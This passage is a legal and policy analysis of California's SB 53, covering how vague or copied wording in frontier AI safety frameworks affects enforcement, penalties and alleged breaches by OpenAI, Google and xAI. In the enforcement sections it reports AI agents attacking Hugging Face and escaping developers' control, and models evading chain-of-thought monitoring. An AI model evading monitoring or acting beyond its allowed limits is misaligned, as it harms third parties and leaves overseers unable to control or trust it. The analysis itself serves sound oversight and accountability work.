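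The count also misses close paraphrases. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". xAI's final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Both clauses give the company the same discretion, but the longest run of words they share is "judgment based on", which is too short to count. A low score therefore cannot show that a company wrote its own text.

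The xAI passage also doesn't prove that one company copied another. SB 53's definition and the Code's four risk descriptions don't explain its wording, but the Code has separate commitments on analysing risk, deciding whether it is acceptable and mitigating it. Anyone alleging copying should also check those commitments, METR's example and earlier company policies. Some of the shared phrases, such as "at appropriate trigger points", come from elsewhere in the Code. Where the wording comes from METR's example, METR permitted the copying.

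A company can also copy from itself, which is usually harmless. OpenAI's second weapons tier nearly repeats the wording of the "High" threshold in its older Preparedness Framework, which METR reproduces. A comparison that included the older policy would find a long match, but this text is among the most specific in the newer document because it states whom the model helps, with what, and compared with which tools.

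### Whether specific text tells readers more

Matching words shows where a text came from but not whether it is useful, which accounting researchers have measured separately. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, scored the risk sections of US companies' annual reports by how often they mentioned particular people, places, organisations, dates and amounts, relative to their length. The stock market reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks.

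That supports preferring specific text, with some reservations. Companies that write specifically may also differ in other ways that affect investors. Frameworks have no share price reaction to test against, and their most important readers are regulators and safety researchers.

The measure can also give a higher score for the wrong details. OpenAI's security section lists four international standards by number, which would raise its score, but any company with the same certifications could publish the same list. The August 2025 version of METR's example contains a precise cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer that pasted this into its own framework would have a measurable limit without having decided that it was right for its models. METR warned that the safeguards in its example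 might not be sufficient for the tiers they accompany.

For a framework, asking whether a sentence would be false if another developer published it is a more useful test than counting names and numbers. OpenAI's statement that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the Code passes. Its sentence about governance practices "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" fails, and xAI published it almost unchanged.

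### Two ways to read shared wording

On a favourable reading, shared wording makes frameworks comparable and shows that companies are following the law. SB 53 supports this reading. In the text archived by AGORA, the legislature finds that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, and the first of the ten matters a framework must address is how the developer incorporates standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The legislature therefore has little reason to object when companies' texts converge.

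Shared vocabulary also makes real differences easier to see. In the excerpts that METR collected in December 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft both have a top weapons tier for a model that helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft also has a lower tier, "High", for a model that gives an expert meaningful help with any novel threat, a case that OpenAI's thresholds do not spell out.

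A shared text can be firmer than a company's own, and OpenAI and xAI would each have bound themselves more tightly by copying METR's example. In the November version of that example, the developer runs lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), after each phase of later training, and before giving new teams access to the model. OpenAI and xAI both write that they "may" run such tests at "appropriate trigger points", which "may include" the release of an updated model.

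The unfavourable reading is that a company with a checklist finds an acceptable sentence for each item and stops. xAI's governance section fits this reading. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they institute internal governance practices, and xAI's section confirms that it has such practices without describing who does what. The reference to risk tiers fits even better, because a drafter who had worked out how xAI accepts risk would probably have noticed that the tiers were missing.

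The two readings apply to different parts of a framework. In a definition, it is usually better to follow the legal text, because a company that rewrites it can narrow it, as OpenAI did by leaving out injuries. The laws leave the substance of thresholds, safeguards and the allocation of responsibility to the developer, so a passage on these that would suit any company does not supply it. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, made a similar division when it proposed a federal law that would set minimum standards without locking in particular technical approaches.

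A rater or regulator can act on shared wording without proving who copied whom. If the wording is in a definition, they can check whether the company changed or dropped anything. If it is in an operative clause, they can ask the company what fact about its own models, staff or procedures the clause describes. xAI could answer that question about its risk tiers by publishing them.

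## Whether California's law penalizes vague frameworks

SB 53 contains no penalty for vague wording as such. Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, as enacted in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer is liable to a civil penalty if it does any of four things:

- fails to publish or submit a compliant document;
- fails to comply with its own framework;
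- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or its compliance with the framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident.

A company can't avoid reporting incidents by writing a vague framework, because the Act defines those incidents. The framework's wording matters for the other grounds for penalties. A vague framework carries a small risk of not meeting the Act's requirements and almost no risk of being breached. The risk of a penalty is greater if the company knew that its vague assurances gave the public a wrong impression.

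### Publishing a compliant document

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten listed matters, from thresholds to internal governance. A company that wrote nothing about securing its unreleased model weights would not meet this requirement, and the Attorney General could prove it from the published text. It is much harder to penalize a company for covering a listed matter in little detail, because the Act sets no minimum level of detail.

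The legislative record favours the company. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing the day before the Assembly passed the bill, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers would only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company may answer that it doesn't do something. OpenAI's sentence that it "may" obtain input from external experts would then be a compliant description of how it uses third parties, because it tells the reader that OpenAI decides case by case. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) contrasts the bill with one that dictates safety standards. It also reproduces a letter in which the bill's sponsors and their allies wrote that companies would simply have to be transparent about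 the approaches they use.

The Attorney General would still have some arguments from the text. The Act requires developers to describe *how* they approach each listed matter, and a sentence that only repeats the listed item does not do that. The Act also defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which suggests procedures that someone could follow. And the legislature directed courts to interpret the Act liberally in favour of its purposes, after finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

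These arguments are stronger against boilerplate than against hedges. "We may use outside testers if our own results are unclear" is a weak promise but a fair description of a practice. A statement that the company has governance practices designed to satisfy the law sounds firmer but does not describe them. The arguments therefore apply more strongly to xAI's governance section, which does not identify who does what, than to many clauses containing "may".

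The clearest test might be the requirement that a company describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. xAI's June 2026 framework refers to risk tiers but does not set any out. The Attorney General could argue that the framework therefore does not meet this requirement. xAI could reply that the Act requires an approach rather than numbers, and that its general criteria for accepting risk count as one. No court appears to have decided how much description is enough.

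Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes using SB 53 as the model for a federal law, goes further. It argues that a company could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That probably overstates the gap, since a document with no protocols would not meet the Act's definition of a framework. But a document with one weak protocol for each listed matter might well qualify.

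### Complying with one's own framework

Precise wording creates the most legal risk for a company here. If a developer writes that it will test every model before release, the Attorney General can check whether it did. Skipping a test doesn't breach a framework that says only that the developer may test models.

A hedged clause can still contain a small enforceable duty. If a company promises to apply further safeguards "as appropriate", the Attorney General would struggle to show that the company's judgment was wrong, but might be able to show that nobody at the company made a judgment. Minutes, emails and the absence of any written assessment would be evidence. This argument works only where the clause commits the company to act when it finds a need, not where it merely says the company "may" act.

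The penalty also covers trivial breaches. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked the legislature to focus enforcement on material failures and to give companies at least 60 days to fix a violation. The enacted penalty section includes neither limit, although the amount of the penalty depends on severity. A developer that published a changelog on day 31 would technically be in breach if it had promised it within 30 days, but not if it had promised it "in due course".

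A company can also drop a promise by changing its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company can do this quickly, even at the expense of public safety, by publishing an updated policy. The Act requires the company to justify a material change, but no one has to approve the change. Because the company has 30 days to publish it, the company could do something the published version forbids and claim that it had already changed the framework internally. The Attorney General could answer that the Act requires developers to publish the framework they follow, but the text doesn't make clear which version is binding before the update is published.

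Vagueness in a framework also affects the transparency reports that accompany new models, because these cover the assessments and other steps that the developer carried out under its framework. If the framework requires little, the reports may have little to summarise.

### False or misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer manages it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Vague wording gives a company less protection under these rules, because a statement can mislead without containing a false fact. The rules also cover statements outside the framework, including those in blog posts, model reports and voluntary policies.

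A company might describe its safeguards as "appropriate" after an internal review has concluded that they would fail. The word is too vague to test against any published standard, but the company's records would show that it did not believe what it implied. The same review would be weak evidence that a sentence such as "we may add safeguards" was misleading, unless the company had already decided never to add any.

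The Act exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption still favours general language, because there is more room for reasonable disagreement about whether a model's risks are acceptable than about whether it refused 95% of dangerous requests in testing.

A vague framework also makes it easier to claim compliance truthfully. If a developer promised to test "where appropriate", tested rarely and then announced that it had followed its framework, the announcement might be true. The Attorney General would have to argue that the announcement misled readers into thinking the framework required more testing. That would be hard to argue when anyone can read the qualifier in the published framework.

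The ban on false or misleading statements about risk applies to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold, but section 22757.15 sets a penalty only for large developers.

### Who enforces the Act, and the $1 million ceiling

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A user, competitor or nonprofit that finds an empty clause can complain to the Attorney General's office. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a company that releases a model without a required test and then uses it for three months has committed one violation or many.

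The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small even for the smallest company covered. A developer just over the revenue threshold takes in about $125 million a quarter, so the maximum is 0.8% of its quarterly revenue. It is a much smaller share for the largest developers. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported, based on a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $17 billion. One maximum penalty would be about 0.006% of that, or roughly eight minutes of revenue. The Attorney General would have to prove 170 violations, each penalized at the maximum, to reach 1% of the quarter's revenue.

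According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the state Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff positions and about $2 million a year for enforcement. A single contested case against a company of Anthropic's size could take up much of that staff and budget.

The Act gives no agency the power to specify in more detail what a framework must contain. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt rules recognising equivalent federal standards for incident reporting, and the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the Act's definitions of covered models and developers. Unless the legislature amends the Act, the meaning of "compliant document" will come from informal guidance or litigation.

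### What legislators removed

SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, and narrower than its own earlier draft. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down and prohibited the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk. These rules did not depend on what companies chose to promise, so a company with a vague safety protocol could still have broken them. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences. Since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been at least $10 million.

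The committee also lists how SB 53 changed before its final passage, and several of the changes affect what happens to a company that writes a vague framework.

| Earlier version of SB 53 | Enacted version | Effect on vague frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits | Nobody outside the company routinely checks what "appropriate" meant in practice |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum of $1 million | The most a breach can cost falls by 90% |
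| No good-faith exemption for misleading statements | Exemption for statements that are both sincere and reasonable | General assurances are easier to defend |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Employees only | Outside testers have no protection under the Act if they report a gap between wording and practice |
| Public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models | Confidential summaries to the state | The public cannot compare these assessments with the framework |

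The September 2025 amendments also simplified the disclosure requirements. In their letter, the trade groups thank legislators for changes to "the level of detail required" of frameworks. This suggests that legislators considered requiring more detail and chose less, which weakens the argument that the Act implicitly requires a detailed framework. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

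New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The version both houses approved set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for a repeat violation. It also required developers to have *reasonable* protocols and safeguards, which Americans for Responsible Innovation sees as a way to hold companies accountable when they fail to protect the public. Under that standard, a court could have found a vague protocol inadequate even if the company had followed it.

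### The incentive to promise less

A company bound only by its own promises lowers its legal exposure by making fewer of them. If F is the penalty for breaking a promise and p is the chance that the Attorney General can prove the company broke it, then:

expected penalty = sum of p × F over every promise in the framework

Each additional promise that an outsider can check raises a developer's potential penalties or leaves them unchanged. The Act gives no credit for promises that go beyond what it requires. A developer that commits to testing five models but tests only four faces a penalty of up to $1 million, while one that made no commitment and tested none faces no penalty for the missing tests.

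Since a company also has to publish a compliant document, its safest option is to describe a lot while committing to little. For example, "Our safeguards may include" followed by a long list of measures covers a listed matter in some detail without binding the company to any of those measures. Google DeepMind's clause on safeguards for misuse takes this form. But Google DeepMind was already writing this way in 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so the Act can't have caused it.

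Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can also reduce their legal exposure by keeping ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, because only a breach of the designated framework is in itself a violation. Having two documents is consistent with this incentive but does not prove that it is the motive, because a company may also want to use the statute's definitions in one and its own in the other.

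The small penalty weakens the deterrent against breaking a framework, but it also weakens the incentive to write a vague one. A company that would barely notice a $1 million fine has little financial reason to weaken a sentence to avoid one. Its lawyers may worry more about an investigation, the disclosure of internal documents, and the publicity that follows a finding that it broke its own safety rules. Those consequences can be serious, and vague wording reduces them too.

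The evidence so far doesn't show that the Act made frameworks vaguer. Zhu's comparison of revisions before and after January 2026 is too small to settle the question, but it shows that companies were loosening their promises before any state could fine them for a breach.

### Replies to the incentive argument

Defenders of the Act can point out that a company has to address all ten matters. This improves on the voluntary period, when a developer could omit internal use or governance altogether. It also helps critics, since a company that writes that it "may" use outside testing has told the public that it does not guarantee any. But requiring a company to address a topic does not ensure that it will do much about it.

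In its letter to the legislature supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A common legal duty would remove some of that pressure. The argument is persuasive for disclosure, because every large developer now has to publish a framework and report on each model. It is less persuasive for the strength of safeguards, because each company writes its own framework, and a cautious developer still competes against rivals bound by weaker text.

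A vague framework can also hurt a company's reputation. A company that promised little and tested little has to publish a nearly empty transparency report just when customers and journalists are paying most attention to its new model. Raters then compare the report with those of other companies. The low scores in SaferAI's study suggest that this pressure has not been enough to produce specific frameworks, but all the texts the study scored predate the Act's main duties.

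The Act's whistleblower protections may be the strongest reply, because they apply even where a framework commits the company to nothing. An employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may go to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Vague wording makes the first ground harder to establish, but the second does not depend on anything the company promised. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

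Employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own lawsuits and may recover attorney's fees if they win. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A whistleblower's documents could also give outsiders evidence they would otherwise lack, for example that staff had judged a safeguard inadequate before the company called it appropriate. The protection depends on employees being willing to use it, and it doesn't penalize dangerous conduct that breaks no rule.

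### A disclosure law or a duty of care

Outside analysts mostly read SB 53 as a disclosure law. Stanford Law School's gap analysis describes the Act as providing "disclosure of intentions" and finds it inadequate for catastrophic risk, where regulators would need verified compliance. The analysis rates the Act "vague" on accountability, because it requires no independent audit, and "vague" on governance, because no dedicated body regulates developers. It rates transparency higher, as "partial". These ratings are based on Stanford's own principles and do not predict how a court would read the Act, but the text does lack an audit requirement and a dedicated regulator.

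*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also describes the Act, like the New York and Illinois laws, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is more favourable, arguing that the standard for catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. If that were right, a company could breach the Act by being careless, even if its framework promised nothing. But the enforceable sections contain no such duty. The closest language is a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and legislative findings can guide interpretation but do not impose penalties. A court might still use the frameworks as evidence in a separate negligence case.

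Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make as it puts the Act into practice. They see the Act as a bargain in which companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. On this account, a vague framework defeats the purpose of the Act even if it satisfies the wording, since officials can't verify a claim the company never made. One member of the writing group has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the report's approach may influence both sides.

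The state government has also moved towards the critics' view. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and that independent testing be mandatory (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals to change the law, and they do not show that the present Act already requires a minimum.

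### What the Attorney General has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta prepared early for a larger role in AI enforcement. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, reported that his office planned to hire an AI expert and investigative technologists. As of early December 2026, however, he does not appear to have published guidance on how detailed a framework must be. Nor does he appear to have sought a penalty for one that was too vague. (The Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with a model release, which OpenAI disputes, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.)

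Attorney General Bonta's main action concerns conduct. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement also mentions that his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

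The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The cover page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, since an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute.

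Bonta's choice of laws may reflect the limits of SB 53. An attack on a company's computers could cause serious harm without approaching the Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Bonta is also asking for an injunction, but section 22757.15 of the Act provides only for a civil penalty. SB 1047 would have explicitly given his office the power to seek an injunction.

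The suit also suggests how little the Attorney General can learn from outside the company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, though OpenAI may contest this. If a state investigator with subpoena power has trouble obtaining internal records, proving how a company used its discretion under a vague clause will be even harder.

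### Whether consumer-protection law reaches vague wording

The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It still applies because SB 53's duties add to those under other laws. The Attorney General could therefore use a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice in an unfair competition case and ask for an injunction. That would add a remedy, but it would not make a vague framework any easier to breach.

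The ban on fraudulent practices is more promising, because a literally true statement can still violate it if it is likely to deceive the public. Bonta's complaint takes this approach. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, but missed signs that agents had escaped. "Constant oversight" is specific enough for evidence to contradict it. He also objects to much vaguer assurances about appropriate safeguards, and relies on what OpenAI allegedly knew to argue that they were misleading. If a court accepts that part of the case, companies will have less reason to think that words like "appropriate" will protect them.

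OpenAI or any other defendant could respond that such language is puffery, meaning praise too general for a reasonable person to rely on. Explicit hedges are safer still for the company, because a company that writes "we may monitor" has warned readers not to expect monitoring. Consumer-protection law could therefore cover a vague sentence that leads people to believe a model is safe, but probably not one that openly leaves the decision to the company.

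Private groups have a harder task than the Attorney General. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A private plaintiff must generally have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show when the practice is a sentence in a safety document that few customers have read.

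The nonprofits want a court to stop further development of the most advanced models, not to rewrite any company's framework. They rely on company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. A vague framework might help their case by showing how little a company had promised to do about a danger its leaders described as extreme. But the case would still depend on whether developing the models is an unfair practice, and even a company with a precise framework could lose on that question.

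## How hedged wording fares when a breach is alleged

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs companies' unannounced policy edits, accused OpenAI in February and again in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety rules. OpenAI denied both accusations, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on either. Both disputes depended on a few hedged words in OpenAI's documents.

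### How to test an alleged breach

A critic or an enforcer can test an allegation in four steps:

1. *Find the binding clause.* This is the exact sentence, in the version in force on the day of the alleged breach, in the document that the developer had designated under the law. A journalist's paraphrase is not enough.
2. *Show that the model or event met the clause's condition.* The best evidence is the company's own statement, because the company can't easily dispute it.
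3. *Show what the company did.* The evidence needed depends on the verb. If the company promised to publish something, its absence from the public record is enough. If the company promised to run a test, a critic has to show that the test never took place, and only the company has the records.
4. *Ask which hedge the company can invoke.* It may be in the same sentence, in another section or in a definition. The company may also read in a condition that the sentence doesn't clearly state.

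### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "high" cyber rating

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that, under this framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated high in any risk area until it has put safeguards in place.

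The dispute concerns only the safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model works against its developers' intentions. OpenAI listed several measures against misuse, including automated monitoring and a trusted access programme for advanced capabilities, but the Preparedness Framework also requires misalignment safeguards. Nolan describes these as designed to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. Fortune (2026) later described the same requirement as applying to large-scale internal deployment, meaning wide use of a model inside the company.

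The Midas Project sets out its side in Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The two sides read the clause differently:

- *The Midas Project:* OpenAI must apply misalignment safeguards to any model with a high cybersecurity rating.
- *OpenAI:* OpenAI must apply them only to a model that has a high rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work unaided for a long time.

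These readings differ only for a model that is rated high and lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI's defense therefore requires it to be right about both the wording and the model's lack of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project has argued that it is wrong about both.

OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until 28 May, so any breach in February would have been of an earlier text. The Midas Project assumed that the binding text was the Preparedness Framework. In Nolan's report, OpenAI disputed the group's interpretation of that document but did not argue that the document lacked legal force.

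OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety report that accompanies the model, settles whether the model met the condition for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as high and "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

Long-range autonomy is harder to establish. OpenAI said that the model had not shown it in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its conclusion, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

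OpenAI resolved the two uncertainties in opposite directions. It assumed that the model was over the cyber capability threshold because it lacked definitive evidence, but concluded that the model fell short on autonomy when it lacked a definitive test. Each choice may be defensible, but only the second spared the company a set of safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, described this incentive in a passage that Gallagher quotes, writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

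Gallagher reports that OpenAI's system card acknowledges, on page 29, that the safeguards in place might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI did not claim to have applied the required safeguards in full, but argued that it didn't have to.

OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. This defence differs from pointing to a phrase like "where appropriate", which readers can see in advance. Readers learned about the extra condition when OpenAI released the model that the condition exempted.

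The Midas Project has the better argument on the wording. If the clause had clearly required both a high rating and long-range autonomy, OpenAI would not have needed to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to deceive its developers or sabotage their work. But that is a reason to write the condition into the framework, which the Midas Project argues OpenAI should have done before the release.

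Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but no court appears to have considered whether to read a safety framework the same way, so it is unclear how one would rule. OpenAI's sincerity would be of limited help, because SB 53's good-faith exemption applies to false or misleading statements, not to a failure to comply with a framework.

In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, experts told Fortune they doubted OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. By then the Frontier Governance Framework was in force, and it contains no equivalent requirement. In it, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate safety mitigations" but does not tie any particular safeguard to any risk tier. A critic relying on the clause from February would therefore first have to show that the Preparedness Framework still had legal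 force.

### The missing risk tiers

The second accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework itself. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them in any of the framework's four categories. The Midas Project put most weight on loss of control, the category closest to the July attack.

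It is easy to confirm that the tiers are missing, but harder to establish whether OpenAI promised to publish them. According to Forlini, the framework commits OpenAI to assign each new model a tier from one to three in every category and to apply different mitigations at each tier. The framework's own wording is looser. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, attaches no specific mitigations to any tier, and never states outright that OpenAI will publish a model's tier.

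#### Sections 2.2 and 2.3 on using the tiers

Two sentences in section 2.2 describe how OpenAI estimates risk, and only one has a hedge. OpenAI writes that it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", which allows it to decide that tiers are unsuitable for a particular model or risk. In an earlier paragraph, it writes that "we estimate the severity and probability of harm" for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, qualified only by "currently". OpenAI has therefore committed to estimating loss-of-control risk, though not necessarily with tiers.

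Section 2.3 gives the Midas Project some further support. OpenAI writes there that it reviews the tiers for each risk category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and that models undergo evaluations before deployment to show whether they may have reached a new tier. It also describes what informs the "determination that a threshold has or has not been reached". These passages don't include the qualifier "where appropriate", and they imply that OpenAI reaches a conclusion about tiers for each model. But they concern its internal process, so OpenAI would comply with section 2.3 even if it settled a model's tier in a meeting and kept the result confidential.

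#### Section 4 on model reporting

Any duty to publish has to come from section 4, which begins with two firm sentences. In the first, OpenAI writes that the results of its risk assessment and mitigation "are documented in a Safety and Security Model Report". A company can document something without publishing it, but OpenAI adds that SB 53 calls these documents transparency reports, and the Act requires developers to publish those. In the second, OpenAI promises to "publish details of these assessments" at a model's launch, either in the system card "or in other reporting".

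The second sentence has a firm verb and a deadline but does not specify what OpenAI will publish. "Details" could mean a full set of results or a few paragraphs. Because of the phrase "or in other reporting", a gap in the system card proves little by itself, and a critic would have to check everything OpenAI published at launch. The sentence doesn't mention tiers or call for a result for each category, but it does require OpenAI to publish something about any assessment it carried out.

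The rest of section 4 concerns what happens after a model's release, and most of it is weaker:

- OpenAI will update a model report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. This applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act.
- Every six months, it will "determine whether to update" the reports on its most capable models. The firm duty is to make a decision, and OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
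- It may also run lighter evaluations, but it doesn't promise to.

None of these sentences would help the Midas Project, because its complaint concerns what OpenAI published at launch.

#### How strong the claim is for each risk

The strength of the claim varies by risk category. The table compares OpenAI's commitments with what it published for GPT-6 Astra.

| Risk | Commitment in the framework | Published for GPT-6 Astra | Strength of the claim |
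|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Estimates the risk; defines three tiers | A "critical" rating under the Preparedness Framework | Weak, because the main result is public under another name |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Estimates the risk; defines three tiers | Evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, which also rates biological capability | Weak, for a similar reason |
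| Harmful manipulation | Still developing an approach; defines no tiers | No tier | Very weak, because there is no tier to publish |
| Loss of control | Estimates the risk; defines three tiers, most of them exploratory | Findings on alignment and monitoring, but no tier | Strongest of the four |

The Midas Project argues that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so OpenAI can't rely on the framework's ratings for that risk. This is mostly right, since the framework leaves out deception and the evasion of monitoring. But it does cover AI self-improvement, which is part of loss of control and the only part for which OpenAI does not call its tiers exploratory.

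OpenAI did publish findings on those subjects in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. It reported that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mainly in tests that instructed them to try. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. These findings probably count as "details" for Astra, which weakens the claim that OpenAI published no loss-of-control assessment. They also make Astra's tier important, because OpenAI's second loss-of-control tier describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including "the capability to evade chain of thought monitoring". OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra has reached that tier.

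The Midas Project's best argument relies on both the framework and the statute. SB 53 requires a transparency report to summarise the results of the assessments a developer carried out under its framework. If OpenAI determined a tier for Astra, that tier was a central result, and leaving it out made the summary incomplete. OpenAI could answer that "where appropriate and practicable" allowed it to estimate the risk another way. It would then have to explain how it reviewed "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting the risk. A regulator could test this by asking for the loss-of-control estimate and the written justification OpenAI promises in section 2.5. If neither existed, OpenAI would have breached two provisions whose main duties are unhedged.

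#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. As it had in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

This reply is reasonable for cyber offence, where a "critical" rating is at least as informative as "Tier 3" would be, but it doesn't explain why there was no tier for loss of control. It also carries a legal risk. If OpenAI relies on assessments under the Preparedness Framework to show that it complied with the Frontier Governance Framework, it will find it harder to argue that promises in the Preparedness Framework are purely voluntary.

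### Allegations against other developers

Gallagher makes similar accusations against Google and xAI, and a different kind of criticism of Anthropic.

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework committed it to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The framework does not define "material", but it would be hard to argue that more than doubling the score falls short of it.

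When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

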